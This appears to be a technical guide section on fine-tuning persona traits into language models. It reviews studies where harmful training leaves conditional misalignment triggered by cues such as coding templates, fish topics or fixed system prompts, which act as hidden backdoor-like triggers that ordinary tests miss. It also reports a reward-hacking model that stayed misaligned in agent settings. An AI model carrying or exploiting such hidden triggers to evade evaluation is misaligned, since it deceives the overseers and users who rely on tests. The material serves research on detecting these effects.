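Trial values of λ should differ by a roughly constant factor, because its effect can span several orders of magnitude. *In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* used 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 1. On medical advice, nearly all of the drop in uptake occurred between 0.03 and 0.3, so the next values to try would be ones such as 0.05, 0.07 and 0.15. The range needs to shift if even the smallest value removes the trait or the largest has no effect.

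The same study added retain data at 1%, 5%, 20% and 50% of the number of harmful examples. When the retain data was chat examples selected by the perplexity gap, with refusals removed, general misalignment after medical training was 11.8%, 1.5%, 0.5% and 0.1%, respectively. Misaligned medical answers stayed between 50% and 53% at all four levels. Adding more retain data took more compute but didn't measurably reduce uptake. The same result can't be expected if the retain prompts resemble the persona prompts, as they would for a trait meant to appear in ordinary chat.

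As the retain set grows, the developer has to add training steps so that the model still sees all the persona data. If the total number of steps stays fixed, the model gets less persona training, and the developer might blame the retain data for the resulting loss of uptake.

A developer who uses both methods needs to tune λ and the retain ratio together, since each changes how much the other is needed. A coarse grid with three values for each takes nine runs. The learning rate and the number of steps also interact with λ, as the second toy model shows. Saving several checkpoints from each run lets the developer compare different training lengths without more training. Elcock and colleagues warn that stopping early may not prevent side effects by itself. In one of their mathematics runs, Qwen2.5-3B's instruction-following score had already fallen by 7.4 points at the first checkpoint they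 tested, and the drop reached 11.8 points by the end.

The developer can then choose the setting with the least spillover among those that reach the required uptake. If none has acceptable spillover, changing the set of preservation prompts is more likely to help than searching over λ more finely.

### Comparing methods at equal uptake

Methods that make the model learn less usually reduce spillover too, so a comparison has to hold trait uptake constant to show that a method preserves behaviour selectively.

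In the medical experiments, a KL penalty at λ = 0.1 left 1.6% of general answers misaligned, and mixing in 5% selected chat examples left 1.5%. But the penalty reduced the harmful share of coherent medical answers to 37%, while the chat examples left it at 77%, as high as ordinary training did. The penalty came close to that uptake only at λ = 0.01, where the harmful share was 73% and 15.4% of general answers were misaligned. At similar uptake, the chat examples therefore left about a tenth as much spillover. This compares a penalty on the training examples with retain data from other prompts, so it doesn't show that retain data would beat a KL penalty on the same chat prompts.

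The comparison should also include ordinary fine-tuning at several training lengths and learning rates, because a method is worth using only if it does better than simply training less. In the first toy model, a penalty with λ = 10 reduces spillover from 0.27 to 0.16, but ordinary training also has a spillover of 0.16 when uptake is 0.58.

Several papers compare methods across a range of settings. *Unifying Stable Optimization and Reference Regularization in RLHF* (2026) varies β for each method and plots reward against KL, so readers can compare rewards at the same distance from the reference. In its experiments on small image classifiers, *RL's Razor* (2025) trained each method at 15 learning rates between 0.000003 and 0.001. A developer can plot spillover against uptake in the same way. A method is clearly better if it has less spillover at every level of uptake. If the curves cross, the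 better method depends on how much of the trait the product needs.

Methods can also be compared on trait expression with the side effect held to a fixed limit. *Persona Dosing* (2026) does this for activation steering, accepting only settings with an average coherence score of at least 75 and then taking the strongest expression of each trait. On Llama, its method scored 75.1 for trait expression and an older steering method scored 41.9. Picking the best setting for each trait favours methods with noisy results or more settings to choose from, so the winning settings need retesting on new prompts.

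Matching models on uptake is not very informative when their scores are near the top of the scale. Two models that both score 99 out of 100 for sarcasm may differ substantially in how strongly training has changed them, and the one with more spillover may have more only because training pushed its sarcasm further beyond what the judge can measure. Harder prompts, such as ones where the user is upset or asks for a plain answer, can reveal the difference.

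Measuring rare side effects also requires large samples. To distinguish a misalignment rate of 1.5% from one of 3% reliably, a developer needs about 1,500 independent answers from each model. Repeated answers to the same few questions provide less information than independent ones, and a developer can't tell from a single training run how much the rate would vary between runs.

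## When containment depends on the wording of the prompt

A model can fit both the persona data and the retain data by learning to tell the two kinds of prompt apart. It then shows the target trait on prompts that resemble the persona prompts and behaves like the reference model on prompts that resemble the retain prompts. The training data don't determine how it behaves on prompts that resemble both, or neither.

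A stronger KL penalty doesn't prevent this. If the model matches the reference on every preservation prompt, the KL penalty is zero at any λ, however the model behaves on other prompts.

### Which difference the model learns

Suppose a developer wants a model to be sarcastic about household matters and give plain answers about law. The persona prompts are household questions typed casually in lower case, and the preservation prompts are legal questions written in formal sentences. The developer intends the topic to determine when the model is sarcastic, but typing style separates the two sets just as well.

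In a toy version, the probability of a sarcastic answer is

σ( −4 + t · household + s · casual ),

where "household" and "casual" are each 1 or 0, and training sets t and s. Any t and s that add up to 8 fit the data equally well.

| t, s | Casual household (persona) | Formal legal (preservation) | Formal household | Casual legal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 0 | 98% | 2% | 98% | 2% |
| 4, 4 | 98% | 2% | 50% | 50% |
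| 0, 8 | 98% | 2% | 2% | 98% |

In the last row, someone who types a question about eviction in lower case gets a joke. The model would score the same in all three cases on new prompts of the two kinds used in training, so testing it on such prompts can't reveal the mistake.

A developer who wants a trait in only one setting needs the model to tell settings apart, and the only worry is that the model will rely on the wrong difference between them. If a trait such as warmth is meant to be general but appears only on prompts that resemble the persona data, the model has failed to learn it as intended. The worst case is a harmful side effect that remains on those prompts, where ordinary tests miss it.

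In *Conditionalization Confounds Inoculation Prompting Results*, Riché and Warncke (2026) use "conditionalization" to mean that a model expresses a learned trait only when certain features of the context are present. They list a fixed system prompt, particular formatting tokens and repeated phrases among the possible causes. Persona datasets often have all three because developers generate them from templates.

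### Conditional misalignment

Conditional misalignment is misalignment that appears only when a prompt resembles the harmful training data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) found that mixing in harmless data can leave a model misaligned in this way.

They first fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on harmless and harmful examples of the same form, all of them recipes. Fish dishes with a poisonous ingredient, such as baked cod with crushed oleander leaves, made up 10%, 20% or 30% of the recipes, and the rest were safe and contained no fish. They then asked the models eight general questions, each in an ordinary version and in one that mentioned fish or the sea, and sampled 100 answers to each.

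With 20% poisoned recipes, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary questions. It gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time to a bored user on a fishing trip, 4.3% of the time to a user who wanted quick money in the maritime industry, and 1.4% of the time when choosing historical guests for a seafood dinner. None of these questions is a request for a recipe, so the cue brought out broad misalignment and not just the trained habit. GPT-4.1 was less contained, giving misaligned answers to several ordinary questions even with 10% poisoned recipes.

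In the second experiment, Dubiński and colleagues mixed two kinds of data that had nothing in common, insecure code and ordinary chat. The chat data consisted of GPT-4.1's answers to prompts from a public dataset. They tested the models with and without a system prompt that asked for the answer as a Python string inside a template. The questions were the same in both cases, so the prompts with the template resembled the chat data in content and the code data in format.

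Without the coding system prompt, fewer than 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned, at every mix up to 90% insecure code. With the prompt, the rates were 22.3% and 31.2% when insecure code made up 20% of the data, and 25.0% and 43.3% when it made up 90%. Raising the share of harmless chat from 10% to 80% lowered GPT-4o's rate with the prompt by less than three points. On some questions, more insecure code led to less misalignment.

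Misalignment also appeared without the exact system prompt. Putting the question inside the code of a web application brought it out, and so did a note that the user was a Python programmer, though to a lesser degree. DeepSeek-V3.1 showed the same pattern. When its harmful data were bad security advice instead of code, a request to explain things to a complete beginner brought out the misalignment.

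Dubiński and colleagues also tried training on harmless chat after the insecure code instead of alongside it. After 10,000 chat examples, almost none of GPT-4o's answers to the ordinary questions were misaligned, but 0.41% were misaligned under the coding prompt, about ten times the rate for the ordinary questions. The remaining misalignment was concentrated in two of the eight questions. Results were similar with a second chat dataset, and in DeepSeek-V3.1 some misalignment persisted after about 43,000 examples.

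Still, 0.41% is far below the 22.3% that remained after mixing. One possible reason is that a mixed dataset keeps reinforcing the harmful behaviour on code until training ends, while nothing reinforces it during a later stage of pure chat. A final stage of plain chat would presumably also weaken a persona trait, along with its side effects.

Dubiński and colleagues think mixing may still be worth doing if developers know its limits, because it often removes misalignment on ordinary prompts and also reduces it on prompts with the cue. For comparison, they cite earlier results in which GPT-4o, trained on insecure code alone, gave misaligned answers to 20% of ordinary questions and 65% of questions reworded to suggest coding.

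Their explanation is that harmful training lowers the loss in two ways, by shifting the model's behaviour everywhere and by teaching it a habit triggered by features such as code templates. Harmless examples counteract the general shift but not the habit, because they don't contain the features that trigger it.

*In-Training Defenses against Emergent Misalignment in Language Models* recommends mixing in chat examples chosen by the perplexity gap. Dubiński and colleagues point out that this is also a form of data mixing, so some of the misalignment it seemed to remove may only be hidden. Models trained on insecure code requested for teaching had also seemed unaffected in earlier results. But GPT-4.1 models trained on those data gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the question came with a note about preparing materials for a class. The rate for GPT-4o models was 0.3%.

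Dubiński and colleagues describe a similar result from a more realistic setting. MacDiarmid, Wright and colleagues (2025) took a model that had learned to cheat in reinforcement learning and gave it safety training on chat-like prompts. Misalignment disappeared on chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on some tests where the model acted as an agent.

### A KL penalty can sharpen the trigger

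Dubiński and colleagues did not test KL penalties. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* partly fills this gap with an experiment that aimed to confine a behaviour rather than remove it. The researchers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B on 6,000 conversations containing risky financial advice, each with the same arbitrary sentence as its system prompt. They then asked general questions unrelated to finance under the training prompt and five others. In some runs, they added a forward KL penalty under the default prompt, as in the goblin experiment.

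| System prompt in training | Misaligned under it, no penalty (%) | Misaligned under others, no penalty (%) | Misaligned under it, KL penalty (%) | Misaligned under others, KL penalty (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A random deployment code | 60.7 | 49.3 | 61.3 | 4.6 |
| A date in 2031 | 60.8 | 40.3 | 59.5 | 2.1 |
| A homunculus persona | 67.0 | 27.7 | 61.1 | 2.4 |
| A session number | 57.1 | 48.8 | 68.8 | 3.3 |

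Without the penalty, the misalignment spread well beyond the training prompt. Adding the penalty almost eliminated misalignment under the other prompts but left it as common as before under the training prompt. This is an excellent result for a developer who wants a trait in one setting only. If the trait is an unwanted side effect, however, the training prompt acts as a hidden trigger that a test without that prompt would be very unlikely to find.

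A developer who trains a persona under a fixed system prompt and anchors the model under the default prompt should expect side effects to remain when the persona's prompt is used. Users of the persona would still encounter them, so testing the default assistant can't show that the persona is safe.

### Two traits in the same answers

Preservation prompts can limit where a trait appears, but they can't separate two traits that appear together in the persona answers. Suppose every warm answer in the persona data also flatters the user. The reference model's answers to the preservation prompts are neither warm nor flattering, so training on them or applying a KL penalty on those prompts opposes both traits.

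In a simple example from *Inoculation Prompting*, Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on school mathematics problems with the answers rewritten in Spanish and in capital letters. The model learned both habits and also showed them on general chat prompts. If a developer wanted the capitals without the Spanish, ordinary English chat in normal type would be the wrong retain data, because the model could fit that data by writing capitalised Spanish for mathematics and normal English for everything else, or by losing some of both habits.

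Extra data can help if its answers show one trait without the other. Tan and colleagues list rewriting the answers in English and adding English data among the existing approaches. For the warm persona, it would help to add warm answers that also tell the user about a mistake. The reference model wouldn't have written these unprompted, so they are improved persona data rather than retain data.

Tan and colleagues propose inoculation prompting instead. During training they add a system prompt that asks for the unwanted trait, here "You always speak in Spanish", and at test time they leave it out. The trained model then almost never used Spanish but still often wrote in capitals. A prompt asking for capitals had the opposite effect. This is probably because a model prompted to speak Spanish already gives Spanish words a high probability, so they contribute little to the loss and cause only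 small changes to the weights. The method isn't perfectly selective, since the Spanish prompt also weakened GPT-4.1's learning of capitals, though not Qwen2.5-7B's.

Inoculation relies on a difference between training and test prompts, so it can also produce a hidden trigger. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by training GPT-4.1 on 90 answers that subtly matched Adolf Hitler's biography and about 3,000 harmless ones. The questions for the 90 answers all asked for the same unusual format. When asked for its name in that format, the trained model identified itself as Hitler 31% of the time.

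They then trained ten models with the system prompt "When roleplaying, adopt an unexpected character". Without that prompt at test time, seven of the ten gave Hitler's name in at most 1% of answers. With it, the nine models in which inoculation had worked gave his name nearly every time. Some also did so under "Never adopt any unexpected characters", which means the opposite. The shared words seem to have mattered more than the meaning, although the results varied greatly between models.

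Training on the model's own answers reduces this problem in some models. In another experiment, Dubiński and colleagues trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions under an inoculation prompt. Under the same prompt, 11.6% of its answers to general questions were misaligned if it had written the training answers itself, compared with 21.6% if Qwen3-32B had written them. When GPT-4.1 was trained on its own answers, two reworded versions of the prompt no longer triggered any misalignment. DeepSeek-V3.1 also benefited from training on its own answers, but Qwen3-32B did not.

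If the developer knows the trigger, a further round of training can weaken its effect. In *Consistency Training Along the Transformer Stack*, Gautam, Shah and colleagues (2026) started from three models that had learned harmful behaviour under an inoculation prompt. They collected each model's answers without the prompt, which were almost all aligned, and trained the model to give those answers with the prompt restored. Misalignment fell to nearly zero under the prompt and also fell under paraphrases of it. Each model's score comes from 40 answers per dataset, so even a score with no misaligned answers is compatible with a true misalignment rate of about 7%.

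These examples work like retain data that contain the cue. Ordinary chat questions trained the model against the harmful habit under the inoculation prompt only when that prompt was placed in front of them. A persona developer could use the method for side effects that appear only under the persona's system prompt, as long as the answers keep the persona and leave out the side effect.

### How a trait reaches other system prompts

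The opposite problem, a trait that spreads beyond its intended context, also depends on the training prompt. *The Persona Hierarchy Model* covers 120 fine-tuned models, one for each combination of two base models, four behaviours and 15 training prompts. The behaviours were mentioning goblins, reasoning briefly, agreeing with wrong answers and cheating on code tests. For each model, the researchers calculated narrowness, the rate of the behaviour under the training prompt minus its average rate under other prompts.

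Before training, they also measured how close each system prompt was to the default persona. They put each of 10,000 pieces of web text after the prompt, averaged the model's activations at the last input token, and compared this average with the one obtained with no added system prompt. The further a prompt was from the default, the more the behaviour was confined to that prompt (an average correlation of 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama 3.1 8B). Training under an unusual persona changes something more local than training under "You are a helpful assistant", which changes something the model uses everywhere.

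To find where the trait was stored, the researchers replaced the trained model's activations with the original model's, one layer at a time and at chosen tokens. When the goblin habit was narrow, replacing them at the system prompt removed much of it. When the habit was broad, the important tokens were the ones that open the assistant's turn, which are the same in every conversation. The technique comes from *The Piggyback Hypothesis of Generalization* (2026), an earlier paper on emergent misalignment by the same four researchers and two others. If these shared tokens carry a trait from one prompt to another, they are a natural place to apply a penalty.

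Earlier training can also weaken containment. In one test, a model first learned to mention goblins with no system prompt. Sycophancy that it later learned under other prompts then spread more widely, and narrowness fell from 20.7 to 7.4 points. In another test, the researchers trained the model to answer web text under a playful-mentor prompt exactly as it would by default, which brought the mentor persona closer to the default one. Cheating that the model then learned under the mentor prompt spread completely, and narrowness fell from 18.5 points to about zero.

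Retain data helps confine a trait when its reference answers are given under the default prompt, but reference answers given under the persona's own prompt before the persona training could make the trait spread further.

*The Persona Hierarchy Model* doesn't fully account for ChatGPT's goblin habit. In its experiments, a goblin habit trained under a playful-mentor prompt mostly stayed under that prompt, with a narrowness of 61.9 points. OpenAI's "Nerdy" prompt was similar, but the habit spread beyond it. Reinforcement learning, the reuse of outputs as training data and the many earlier stages of training may explain the difference. The study also covers only system prompts, so it is unclear whether distance from the default matters in the same way when the context is a long conversation or a document.

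### How a trait reaches other subjects

In *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned five models with 7 to 14 billion parameters to give unsafe advice or to be sycophantic in one subject, then measured how much that trait spread to other subjects. They varied the learning rate, the length of training, the amount of data and other settings.

For each pair of subjects, the results lay close to a single line once the rates were transformed:

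Φ⁻¹(rate in the other subject) ≈ α + β · Φ⁻¹(rate in the trained subject).

Φ⁻¹ converts a rate into the corresponding point on a normal distribution, so 50% becomes 0, 90% becomes 1.28 and 10% becomes −1.28. With invented values of α = −0.8 and β = 0.6, a model that gives unsafe medical advice 50% of the time would give unsafe do-it-yourself advice 21% of the time. If the medical rate were 90%, the do-it-yourself rate would be 49%, and if the medical rate were 10%, it would be 6%.

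Changing the training settings mostly moved models along the line, so those that spread the trait less did so because they had learned it less. LoRA and weight decay, which both restrict how far the weights can change, made little difference to the slope β. The fit predicted left-out models well for sycophancy (a median R² of 0.94, where 1 is perfect) and less well for unsafe advice (0.67).

Training only the last three layers gave a lower slope for unsafe advice than training only the first three in all ten pairs of subjects. In Qwen2.5-14B, the slope was also lower than when training the whole model, by a median of 0.28. The choice of layers made almost no difference for sycophancy. Sycophancy was about as common in new subjects as in the training subject, so a developer can't rely on distance between subjects to contain it.

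Mukherjee and colleagues did not test retain data or KL penalties, but other studies suggest that these can move a model off the line. In the medical-advice experiments, for instance, selected chat examples greatly reduced general misalignment with no measurable loss of uptake. But the general questions used to measure misalignment resemble the chat examples. A model that has learned to separate chat from medicine would look well contained on those questions, and might do worse on a casual question that mentions a hospital.

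### Testing with matched and mixed prompts

Developers can use matched prompts to test whether a behaviour depends on a cue. They write each test question twice, with and without a feature of the persona data, and compare the answers. They should also give both versions to the reference model, since the cue may change behaviour even without fine-tuning. In some experiments, Dubiński and colleagues also used a model trained on secure code as a control, which showed that the misalignment came from the harmful content and not from training on code.

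The developer can choose the cues by listing every way the persona prompts differ from the preservation prompts, such as system prompt, length, formatting, language, subject and number of turns. A simple text classifier trained to tell the two sets apart can find differences that a person would miss. If the classifier can separate them by punctuation alone, the model could have learned to do the same.

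Mixed prompts, which combine features of both sets, show which difference the model has learned. In the sarcasm example, these are the formal household questions and the casual legal ones. If the model answers the first sarcastically and the second plainly, it has learned to distinguish them by topic, as the developer intended. For a trait meant to be general, the test is whether it still appears on prompts written in the style of the retain data.

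Mixed prompts like these can also go into the training data, with different ones held out for testing. Sarcastic answers to formal household questions and plain answers to casual legal ones make typing style useless as a signal, and in the toy model they force s to be zero. Varying the wording of a fixed system prompt during training should also help a trait generalise. However, Riché and Warncke found that rephrasing inoculation prompts often made them much less effective at suppressing the unwanted trait.

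Hidden side effects can be rare even when the prompt contains the cue. If 8.7% of answers are misaligned, as for the fishing trip, a tester needs about 33 answers to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one misaligned answer. If only 0.41% are misaligned, as after the later chat training, the tester needs about 730. A tester who never uses the right cue may need far more.

Dubiński and colleagues warn that someone who doesn't know the harmful training data is unlikely to guess the cues, and that searching through all possible triggers may be impractical. A persona developer is more likely to guess them, having chosen both datasets. But a cue can still come from something nobody thought of as a feature of the data. OpenAI began to worry about the goblins in ChatGPT because more and more of its employees were reporting them, not because a test had caught them.
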